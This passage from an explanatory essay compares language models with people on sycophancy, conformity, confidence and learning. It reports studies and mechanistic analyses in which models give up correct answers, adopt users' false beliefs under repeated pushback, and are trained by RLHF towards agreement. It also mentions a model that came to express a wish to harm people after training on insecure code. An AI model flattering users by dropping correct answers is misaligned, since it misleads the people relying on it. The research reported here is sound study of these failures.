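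Showing Gemma its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, even though a model's guess about where Ban Pa Sak is adds no new information about the location. This looks very much like the human choice-supportive bias.

### How far should advice move anyone?

The 85% switching rate includes advisers with a stated accuracy of 90% or 100%, whose advice it would be foolish to ignore. Whether the model over-reacted depends on how far a sensible reasoner would have moved. To estimate this, Kumaran and colleagues used an ideal observer that takes the adviser's stated accuracy at face value and applies Bayes' rule.

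Suppose a model is 75% sure of option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is correct, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. So

P(B | adviser says A) = (0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225/0.4 = 56.25%.

The model should become much less sure but keep B. If the adviser says B instead,

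P(B | adviser says B) = (0.75 × 0.7) / (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 0.525/0.6 = 87.5%.

The same adviser should therefore lower the model's confidence by 18.75 points by disagreeing, or raise it by 12.5 by agreeing. The fall is larger because disagreement is less expected. Someone who is 75% sure of B should expect this adviser to say B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. The average of the two outcomes, 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 56.25%, has to equal 75%. Otherwise the person could predict which way the advice would move them on average, and should already have moved that way. For someone who starts at 90%, the ideal fall is about 10.6 points and the ideal rise about 5.5, so disagreement should move their confidence nearly twice as far as agreement.

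So we can't conclude that a model over-reacts just because criticism lowers its confidence more than agreement raises it. The same would be true of a perfect reasoner. Kumaran and colleagues instead divided each change in confidence by the change the ideal observer would have made. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's average ratio was 2.58 after disagreement and 1.10 after agreement. In the example, a ratio of 2.58 would lower confidence in B by about 48 points to 27%, and the model would switch to A when it should have kept B.

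When its answer was hidden, Gemma switched more readily than an ideal reasoner would. With two options, an ideal reasoner abandons an answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so the threshold for switching should equal the adviser's accuracy. With advisers who were right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77%, 92% and 96% respectively. It should have ignored the 50% adviser, because on a two-option question that advice is no better than a coin toss.

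The benchmark assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. The prompt said that the two had learned from the same data, so a careful reasoner might expect them to make the same mistakes. But this doesn't justify Gemma's behaviour in a case like the example. Suppose the model and the adviser are right together 60% of the time, instead of the 52.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. Then only the model is right in 15% of cases and only the adviser in 10%, so after a disagreement the model should still be 60% sure of its answer. Its confidence should therefore fall less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

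The two biases partly cancel. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final confidence averaged 9 points above the ideal if its answer was visible and 30 points below if the answer was hidden. Testing only with the answer visible would have made Gemma's confidence seem fairly reasonable.

Only the first of these biases resembles the human findings. People usually give advice too little weight, whereas Gemma gave opposing advice far too much. The comparison is loose because Kumaran and colleagues tested no people. In human studies, participants usually revise a numerical estimate and are rarely told exactly how accurate the adviser is.

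### Why does a model stick to what it said?

A simpler explanation for the choice-supportive bias is that the model copies whatever answer is already in the text. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a trivial task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was still taking the question into account. This rules out blind copying, but the model could still be relying on the earlier answer when a question is hard, which is when copying would be most useful.

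Perhaps, then, text in the context simply counts for more than knowledge stored in the weights. The researchers invented cities and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The bias remained, with switching rates of 17.2% when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. (The preprint is inconsistent about its size, and describes it in one place as no different from the original bias and in another as significantly smaller.)

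Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma switching 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the model has a drive for consistency with *its own* earlier choices. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight. A better control would have stated the same accuracy for both sources. Even if the bias still disappeared under that control, the result would fit the imitation account, since people in stories, interviews and arguments tend to defend their own statements more than a stranger's.

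Both biases appeared in larger models too. The table gives the share of answers that changed after opposing advice. It also gives the average change in confidence when the first answer was hidden, as a multiple of the ideal change.

| Model | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Reaction to disagreement | Reaction to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
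| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

OpenAI did not give access to the scores needed to calculate o1-preview's confidence. Showing GPT-4o its own answer did little to stop it from switching after opposing advice, though it almost eliminated switching when there was no advice (0.7%, compared with 35.2% when the answer was hidden). A small DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights did not follow the pattern at all. It changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after disagreement (33.7%), which suggests that it could not use the advice.

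The researchers also fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on trivia questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its answer was visible. The fitted model predicted Gemma's choices on school mathematics problems quite well, so the biases extend beyond questions about latitude.

### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Models still show part of this pattern. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 short conversations. Each conversation contained a question, an answer already given and one line from the user. They compared it with the same conversation without that line. Many of the questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong.

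Huang and Zhang first measured how often models changed their answers without any pressure. The models kept the earlier answer much more often than they would have if the second answer were an independent draw from their usual mix of answers. When the earlier answer was planted and was one the model usually rejected, models switched about 53% as often as independent draws would if it was a bare verdict, and about 40% as often or less if it came with reasons. These results replicate the finding that models tend to keep an earlier answer, on newer models and a quite different kind of question. Huang and Zhang didn't repeat the test of whether it matters whose answer it was. They also didn't compare the models with an ideal observer, so the finding that models over-react to disagreement by a factor of two or three still rests on the older models.

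How often a model gives in depends heavily on what the user says. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only questioned the answer. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control, while a mild challenge added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposing opinion added 13.1 points and the mild challenge added 21.7. Across ten of the models, the rankings from the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01), so a ranking of models by sycophancy could look very different if the test used different wording.

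The models also gave way more easily when they were unsure, as a sensible person would. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers had varied than on questions it had always answered the same way. But there were so many consistently answered questions that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the models most swayed by an opposing opinion.

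On arithmetic questions, where a flip can be right or wrong, two models' flips looked similar, but the models behaved very differently. When users objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often began to write out its working, which we would call checking if a student did it. Under most of the polite objections, the share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it flipped in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

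*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers after a plain "Are you sure?" and 15–34% after a false counter-claim. Many of the changes after a false counter-claim were from right to wrong, and these made up 13–27.5% of judgments.

Tests that raise only one objection overstate how well models keep their answers. *SPINE* uses a simulated user that keeps adapting its objections, and counts a collapse when the model asserts the user's false belief as an unconditional fact. On questions that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights weigh cars, four commercial models of 2026 had collapsed in 25–51% of conversations by the fifth turn and in 65–97% by the twenty-fifth. GPT-5.6 Terra held out best and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst. (Between 2% and 8% of the conversations counted as collapses because the model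 had not stated the correct position in the first place.) On questions that assumed a stereotype, the rates were lower, at 20–62% by turn 25.

These numbers are worrying for anyone who relies on a chatbot in a long argument, but we can't tell from them whether people would do better. The simulated user never concedes, tires or changes the subject. Many people would end such a conversation long before the twenty-fifth turn, and some of those who stayed might say "fine, you're right" to get away. A model that answers every message can agree, but it can't leave. To compare models with people, we would need people to sit through the same objections.

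### One model against a group

Asch's experiment is easier to copy, and Soffer and colleagues ran a version of it on 12 models that anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion weights. They drew the lines as rows of equals signs and added eight sets of questions on science and logic. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, before they showed it the same wrong answer from seven invented participants.

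The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average, below the human 32%. On the line task itself, five of the 12 models exceeded the human rate, all with 8 billion weights or fewer. But small models were bad at the line task even without pressure, whereas Asch's participants could see which line was right. Models with up to 4 billion weights got 48% right, when guessing among three options would give 33%, so some of the correct answers they later abandoned must have been lucky guesses.

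Following a majority is often reasonable. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an answer to a two-option question, and seven independent people who are each right 60% of the time all choose the other. By Bayes' rule, the person's confidence should fall to about 35%. A model that conforms on a hard logic problem may be using the others' answers as evidence. Asch's result is famous because his participants had so little need for such evidence. The usual explanation is that many of them conformed because they didn't want to stand out.

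The models differ most clearly from people in how they respond to an ally. One dissenter cut human conformity from 32% to 5.5%. In the 12 models, one correct answer among the seven left conformity about the same (14.1%), and in five models it rose. The four largest conformed less, but their average fell only from 7.1% to 6.0%. Small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the allies nearly outnumbered its supporters, as if they were counting votes. For a person, an ally seems instead to show that one can disagree.

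Group labels shifted the models' conformity in the same direction as people's. Conformity rose to 16.7% when the prompt put the model and the majority in the same group and fell to 7.6% when it put them in different groups. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect. The rise is far smaller than the 58% that Abrams and colleagues found in people. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, ordinary conformity halved to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared.

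All 12 of these models are now old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six current ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill a gap in a sentence, such as "the ____ destruction of the rainforest", to see which words it chose most often. They then had it choose between pairs of words, first on its own and then after invented participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

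All six models conformed, but only towards plausible words. When the group chose a word that the model itself sometimes used, that word's share of the answers rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. With ten participants, the share rose by 30 points for a new word close in meaning to the model's favourite, and didn't rise at all for a word with a largely different meaning. This last case is the closest to Asch's experiment, because the group recommends something that plainly doesn't match, and here the models conformed less than his participants did. The other two cases are more like asking friends which of two good words sounds better.

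The effect grew with the number of participants up to five and changed little from five to ten. Asch found a similar levelling off in people, at about three confederates. The parallel is interesting, but almost any influence has to level off eventually.

### Changing an attitude to match an essay

People change their views to fit their own behaviour, as well as under pressure from others. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, holding an attitude that clashes with one's behaviour is uncomfortable, and people often reduce the discomfort by changing the attitude. In a common experiment, people write an essay for a position they don't hold and then move towards it, especially if they felt free to refuse, because people who had no choice can blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

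Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a similar task in two preregistered studies, with plans recorded in advance. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Its ratings moved in the direction of the essay, and considerably further when the prompt seemed to let it choose which essay to write. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments study finds*, the researchers had told GPT-4o not to base its ratings on the essay.

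The first result isn't surprising. The essay was still in the context, and in most text, praise for someone is followed by a good rating of him. An instruction to ignore the essay may not be enough to prevent this, just as people told not to think of something often think of it anyway.

The effect of choice is harder to explain without dissonance, because the essay was in the model's context in both conditions. Human researchers also use this effect to tell dissonance from simple persuasion. But an essay is much better evidence of its author's opinions when the author chose which side to argue. A program that predicts what such an author would write next should therefore give more extreme ratings after a free choice, with no discomfort involved. The human experiments are also described in many textbooks, so GPT-4o had probably seen descriptions of the expected result in training.

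Lehr and colleagues call the behaviour a "functional analog of humanlike selfhood" and leave open how closely it reflects the way people change their attitudes. "Selfhood" still seems a strong word for the result. Attributing the same essay to another writer, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers, would test whether authorship matters at all, but not whether anything in the model works like the discomfort thought to drive the change in people. The evidence so far also concerns a single model from 2024.

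### People and models in the same experiment

Most of these comparisons take their human data from other laboratories and other decades. Two studies tested people and models with the same procedure, but neither measured how often people or models gave up a correct answer.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study published in 2025 in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia questions and a drawing game like Pictionary. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, and their actual scores were roughly similar. Only the people adjusted their estimates when asked afterwards how well they had done. So models that give up an answer too readily when a user objects may also fail to lower their confidence after doing badly, which is a much better reason to lower it.

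The other study, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), looked at agreement in conversation. Participants discussed a donation with a human adviser or a language model, or received no advice. The models were more sycophantic than the human advisers, according to both the participants' ratings and an analysis of the chat logs. The logs are better evidence because participants knew when they were talking to a model, which may have affected their ratings. When advisers recommended a split of the money, the average amounts were almost the same (£36.70 from models and £35.90 from people), and participants' final donations did not differ between the groups. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, whereas the models came to resemble them by adapting to each person's point of view during the conversation.

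## What inside a model produces its pushback?

A chatbot could keep its answer after an objection for at least four reasons. It may weigh the objection against some internal measure of how likely its answer is to be right. Its post-training may have rewarded firmness, or rewarded agreement in the case of a chatbot that gives in. It may be playing a character that its developers trained to be candid. Or it may be continuing a kind of argument that is common in its training text. The transcript could look the same in all four cases, so the useful evidence comes from how developers trained the model and from what researchers can measure and change inside it.

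### Does a model use its own confidence?

Someone who is nearly sure that a shop shuts at six is more likely to argue about it than someone who is guessing. Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from its output probabilities, but this doesn't mean that anything in the model uses it.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its choice to answer a question or abstain. In a four-phase experiment, they gave 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and large models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

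In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options, and GPT-4o chose correctly 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy, as in the latitude experiments. Because the models could not abstain, a decision to abstain could not have affected this measure of confidence. The researchers measured verbal confidence separately by showing each model its own answer and asking it to pick one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

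Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer (in fact they all had one). GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, more often where its Phase 1 confidence had been low. Leaving out a small term for the difficulty of the question, the fitted rule was

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*T* − *C*)/τ)),

where *C* is confidence, *T* is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ is how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, *T* was about 77% and τ about 20 percentage points. By this rule it would abstain on about 73% of questions at a confidence of 57%, and on about 27% at a confidence of 97%.

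The researchers compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention: how hard the question was, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and its topic and wording. Confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any of the others. But it predicted abstention only loosely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had been higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 90% of the time. Abstaining strictly on the questions where it was least confident should therefore have raised accuracy much further, so something besides confidence must also have influenced its choices.

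Phase 3 tested for a causal effect with activation steering, which means changing a model's internal signals while it runs. The researchers recorded Gemma's signals just before it answered each of 50 questions, all of which it got right. It strongly favoured a real answer over abstaining on 25 of them, and only weakly on the other 25. The researchers averaged the signals within each group and used the difference between the two averages as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from Gemma's signals on 500 other questions.

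Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, because it attempted questions it would otherwise have skipped.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how the steering worked. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. In log-odds, the total effect was −0.82 and the two indirect effects were −0.55 and −0.22. A direct effect of −0.32 also remained. (The parts don't add up to the total because the statistical model is not linear.)

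These percentages probably overstate how well the experiment isolates confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built the direction from the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so we should expect it to move probability between the two. The first mediator is also very close to the choice itself, since a model that always picks its most probable option abstains exactly when abstention is the most probable. A direction from Phase 1, when the model could not abstain, would have made the test stricter, but the researchers followed the standard practice of building the direction from the situation in which they would apply it. The experiment still shows that a signal present before the answer affects whether the model answers or abstains.

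In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The threshold and Phase 1 confidence influenced GPT-4o about equally, with standardised effects of 1.03 and 1.09. But GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it abstained half the time. Gemma hardly responded to the wording used for GPT-4o, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made it abstain most reliably.

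Verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the output probabilities. It was a worse guide to correctness than those probabilities, and its correlation with them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers could predict 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence and 39% of the variance in verbal confidence from Gemma's internal signals just before the answer. They suggest that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) describes another study by Kumaran, in which steering Gemma along a direction specific to verbal confidence also changed how often it abstained.

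Abstaining is different from holding out against a person. In this experiment nobody objected to GPT-4o's answers, and the model could either answer or say nothing, with no rival answer to accept. A model that abstains when it is unsure may still give way as soon as someone objects. But the experiment does make half of the confidence explanation more credible, since models seem to have an internal state that works something like confidence and affects what they do. The other half is that this state affects whether a model gives way to an objection. The evidence for that is only a correlation between initial confidence and changes of mind in the latitude experiments. If the same state controls both abstaining and giving way, raising it before an objection should make a model keep more of its answers, including wrong ones.

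Lee did try steering on pushback. Where it had any effect, the number of right answers the model abandoned and the number of wrong answers it corrected rose or fell together. A general increase in confidence would make both numbers fall, but so would a general decrease in willingness to agree. Lee also tried steering only when the answer seemed likely to be right, but this achieved little of the gain possible with certain knowledge of which answers were right. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, could not find a usable direction for giving in, though their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

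Low confidence doesn't fully explain why models yield to objections. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B yielded on 52.3% of a set of medical diagnosis questions, and on 48.9% of those where it had shown no uncertainty. A model also may not have a single level of confidence. Tran tracked four common measures of confidence through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that they often moved in different directions. The confidence the model stated fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy stayed the same, while the probability of its answer's wording often rose.

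### How training can reward agreement

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was common among commercial assistants, and traced part of it to the people who rate replies. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), the raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates. Their preferences affect the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of two replies is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly.

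A small bias among raters can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical treatment, the difference between two replies' rewards is the log of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters prefer the agreeable reply 60% of the time, it scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training raises the expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution is

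odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(reward difference / β).

Suppose that a model agrees 20% of the time before training, so the odds are 1 to 4, and that β is 0.2. The odds are multiplied by about 7.6 and the model ends up agreeing about 65% of the time. If raters had preferred the *firm* reply by the same margin, the rate would have fallen to about 3%. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

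*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more agreeable model. It also proposes a change to training that prevents agreement from increasing but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the normally trained one. Developers can also train directly for firmness. Tran mentions work by Jerry Wei and colleagues in which further training on simple synthetic examples made models less sycophantic.

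Ratings may not be necessary. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) trained two pretrained Gemma models in two steps, first on sample replies and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows how often each version reversed a correct answer when challenged with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2.0% | 58.0% |
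| Sample replies added | 63.0% | 59.2% |
| Preference pairs added | 56.0% | 55.3% |
| Google's own post-training | 76.2% | 75.5% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that training on sample replies alone can make a model sycophantic. Their evidence is convincing for the smaller model. The larger one already reversed most of its correct answers when challenged, before any post-training. The sample replies barely changed that, although they raised its scores on other measures, such as validating the user's feelings. Training on preference pairs made both models slightly firmer when challenged, so preference data don't always reward giving in.

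The researchers also looked for internal signals that respond to being in a conversation with someone. Both pretrained and post-trained models could work out who was being spoken to, and they usually did this worse without the signals. But strengthening or weakening the signals changed sycophancy reliably only after post-training. In the post-trained models, 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma and 54 of 60 for Llama moved significantly in the expected direction, compared with none for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama in the pretrained versions. The strongest signal raised Gemma's rate of reversed answers from 75.5% to 85.1%, while steering the opposite way lowered it only to about 73%.

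### Where the objection takes effect

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how a user's opinion reaches the model's answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with attention heads that carry information from earlier words to the current position. The researchers selected questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. They ran the model on both versions of each question, then copied internal signals from the run without the suggestion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to find where this restored the right answer.

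Some signals would carry any answer, whether or not an opinion had influenced it, so the experiment included a control with no opinion. In the control, the letters of two options were swapped, and the model correctly changed its letter. Copying made a difference only from layer 17 onwards in the control, but from around layer 12 when the user gave an opinion. The opinion therefore takes effect before the model has retrieved an answer, and biases what it retrieves. This doesn't fit the idea that the model first settles on the right answer and then hides it out of politeness.

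Copying the signals of four early heads reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% (the researchers had selected only questions that the model answered sycophantically) to 13.5%. These heads do more than copy words, because mostly the same ones were involved when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

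When the user expressed doubt without suggesting an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Several of the others carried the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. This could help explain why Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between models' rankings under an opposing opinion and their rankings under a mild challenge. Tran found a similar difference in behaviour. Models moved towards an answer when the user supplied one, while a challenge without an answer unsettled correct answers but didn't steer models towards any particular alternative.

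In Chen and colleagues' experiment, expressing doubt without giving a reason overturned only 0.8% of the answers from the post-trained Gemma 2 9B. Sun and colleagues overturned 75.5% of the same model's answers with nearly the same words. Chen and colleagues had kept only questions that the model answered correctly however they rearranged the options, so Gemma may rarely change answers that it gives reliably, as the confidence explanation would predict. They also read the model's answer from the probabilities of the four option letters, which may have given a lower rate than other scoring methods.

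All of these results come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights giving short answers. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning first, agreement develops as the model writes rather than being fixed by the prompt. The model's internal signals predicted how strongly it would agree, with an R² of up to 0.74.

### Continuing a familiar argument

The pretrained Gemma 2 9B reversed 58% of its correct answers, although nobody had trained it to be an assistant or to be polite. Text prediction would explain this. When someone in a written conversation says "I don't think that's right", the answer before it is often wrong and the next speaker often corrects it, so an objection makes a correction more likely to come next.

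Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the pretrained version of Llama and found that seven of its ten strongest opinion-carrying heads were the same as in the post-trained version. So in this model, the mechanism for following an opinion comes largely from learning to predict text. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of these heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer, but hardly changed the later heads that retrieve answers.

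Patterns learned from human writing could also explain why a model stands firm, since people often defend their positions in writing. But an explanation that fits both conceding and arguing is too flexible. Unless we say which texts the model is drawing on, we can't predict which it will do, or explain why it would defend one answer and drop another in similar conversations.

### Playing a candid character

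The character explanation is more specific about what kind of speaker the model is imitating. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out a version of it in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people and fictional characters, because modeling someone's beliefs and aims makes it easier to predict what they will write. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and presents the Assistant as a combination of fragments from many speakers.

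Marks and colleagues argue that this explains some odd results of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code unasked, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the prompts asked for insecure code, because, they reason, the code was then evidence of an obedient author rather than a malicious one. By the same reasoning, training a model to correct users' medical mistakes frankly should make it franker about history too, because the training makes it more like a frank person.

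Some evidence from inside models supports this. Marks and colleagues cite work that found signals active when people in the training text behave sycophantically, and strengthening these signals makes the Assistant sycophantic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. Anthropic reports a direction that corresponds to Assistant-like behaviour and lies close to helpful, professional human types.

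Developers train character deliberately. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it added "character training" to Claude 3 to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes the same account, in which Anthropic says researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. But Anthropic itself calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science", and these descriptions of its own product don't measure how much pushback the training produced. Open-mindedness could even make a model give way more easily.

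Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their explanation is. Anthropic says that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025, and that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like personas. If it does, the explanation may fit current models less well than the ones that inspired it.

A model's candid manner may be its own even if it comes from a company's training, since people also learn firmness through training. Children learn from their parents when to stand their ground, and barristers practise keeping to a line of argument. Hospitals teach nurses to challenge a surgeon who is about to make a mistake, and we still consider a nurse's objection her own.

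This is a good reply to an objection that rests only on where the disposition came from, but it doesn't show that the model exercises judgement. We credit the nurse because she speaks up when something seems wrong with the patient. If the course had taught her to challenge every third operation, her firmness would be just as trained, but we would think much less of it. So we should ask whether a model's firmness depends on the quality of its answer and of the objection. The evidence so far suggests that it partly does. Models give way more readily when they are unsure, but they also abandon answers they seemed certain of.

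### Which explanations can be true together

All four explanations can be true of the same model, because pretraining and post-training are causes in the model's past, while confidence and character are supposed to be present in the finished model. Post-training could set how confident a model must be before it stands firm. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested abstained between 27% and 82% of the time in Phase 2, but confidence predicted abstention in every one of them. Differences in training may explain why the rates varied, though the researchers leave this open.

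The character and pattern explanations are compatible, since a character is a pattern in how one speaker writes. Playing a character may also require something like confidence. A novelist writing a convincing doctor has to keep track of what the doctor knows and how sure she is of it, and a model playing a candid expert may have to do the same.

The explanations conflict only if someone claims that one of them is enough. Continuing the surface form of a dispute does not by itself explain why an opinion that shares no words with the answer works through the same attention heads as one that names it. Confidence alone does not explain why Qwen 2.5 32B yielded on nearly half of the questions where it had shown no doubt. Ratings cannot be the only source of sycophancy either, since Gemma 2 9B gave up many correct answers before anyone had rated its replies.

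## Do models' learning curves have the same shape as people's?

People often write down their arguments but seldom record the wrong guesses they made while working out a rule, so a learning curve should be harder to copy from text than an argument. If a model made the same mistakes as people at the same stages of learning, that would be better evidence for the cognition account than a right answer at the end. The comparison is awkward because a model can learn in two different ways.

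### Learning in a conversation and learning in training

Training changes a model's weights in response to its errors, but in-context learning leaves them unchanged. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compare in-context learning with working memory, which people use to keep a phone number or a new rule in mind. They compare learning in the weights with changes in the connections between nerve cells, which support long-term memory and skills. Chess needs both kinds of learning, since a beginner can work out how the knight moves in minutes but takes years to get a feel for complicated positions.

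Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, measured both kinds of learning with one task. Participants saw a picture inside a ring of other pictures and digits, and had to press the right digit. They could memorise a digit for each picture, or notice that the right digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. The researchers later used new pictures to test whether participants had learned the rule, and familiar pictures that were missing from the ring to test whether they had memorised the digits.

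What people learned depended on how often the pictures repeated. When all the pictures were equally common in training, participants scored 85.7% on the rule test and 7.3% on the memory test, where guessing gives about 10%. When a few pictures dominated, they scored 17.0% on the rule test and 97.4% on the memory test.

Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, showed the same reversal. They had trained only on this task, so they can't have picked up the pattern from human text. The task itself must be part of the explanation, since memorising helps less when each picture comes up rarely. But two older types of network learned the same training material without difficulty and still couldn't apply the rule to new pictures.

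### Six ways to sort eight shapes

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the classic experiment on how people learn categories. Participants saw eight shapes, which were squares or triangles, large or small, and black or white. In blocks of 16 trials, they put each shape into category A or B and then found out whether they were right. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight shapes for category A. These reduce to six types if we treat two as the same when one can be turned into the other by swapping features, a feature's two values, or the category names.

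In Type 1, one feature determines the category, so category A might contain all the black shapes. In Type 2, two features together determine it, as when A contains the black squares and the white triangles. Types 3, 4 and 5 are rules with exceptions, which we can make by taking the four black shapes and exchanging one for a white shape. In Type 5 the two exchanged shapes differ only in colour, in Type 3 they also differ in one other feature, and in Type 4 they differ in all three. In Type 6, any two shapes in the same category differ in exactly two features, and a learner can do little except memorise every shape.

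People find Type 1 easiest, then Type 2, then Types 3 to 5, and Type 6 hardest. In Type 2, colour alone doesn't help, because half the black shapes are in each category, and the same is true of shape and size. Someone who went by general resemblance would find Type 4 much easier than Type 2, since every shape in a Type 4 category shares at least two features with a typical member. People do better on Type 2, which suggests that they look for a rule they can state.

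In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues tested whether this order could come from the kinds of problem people meet in everyday life. They asked Claude 2, a language model from 2023, to invent about 10,000 sorting problems, such as telling healthy from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein. They then trained a small transformer on these problems to predict each item's category from the items before it. Training on many tasks to get better at learning new ones is called meta-learning. After training, they froze the weights, so the network could learn the shapes only in context. They call the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference, or ERMI.

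For comparison, they trained an identical network on artificial problems in which a weighted sum of the features decides the category. The table gives average error rates over 15 blocks. The human figures come from a 1994 replication.

| Type | People | ERMI | Network trained on weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 8.9% | 40.9% |
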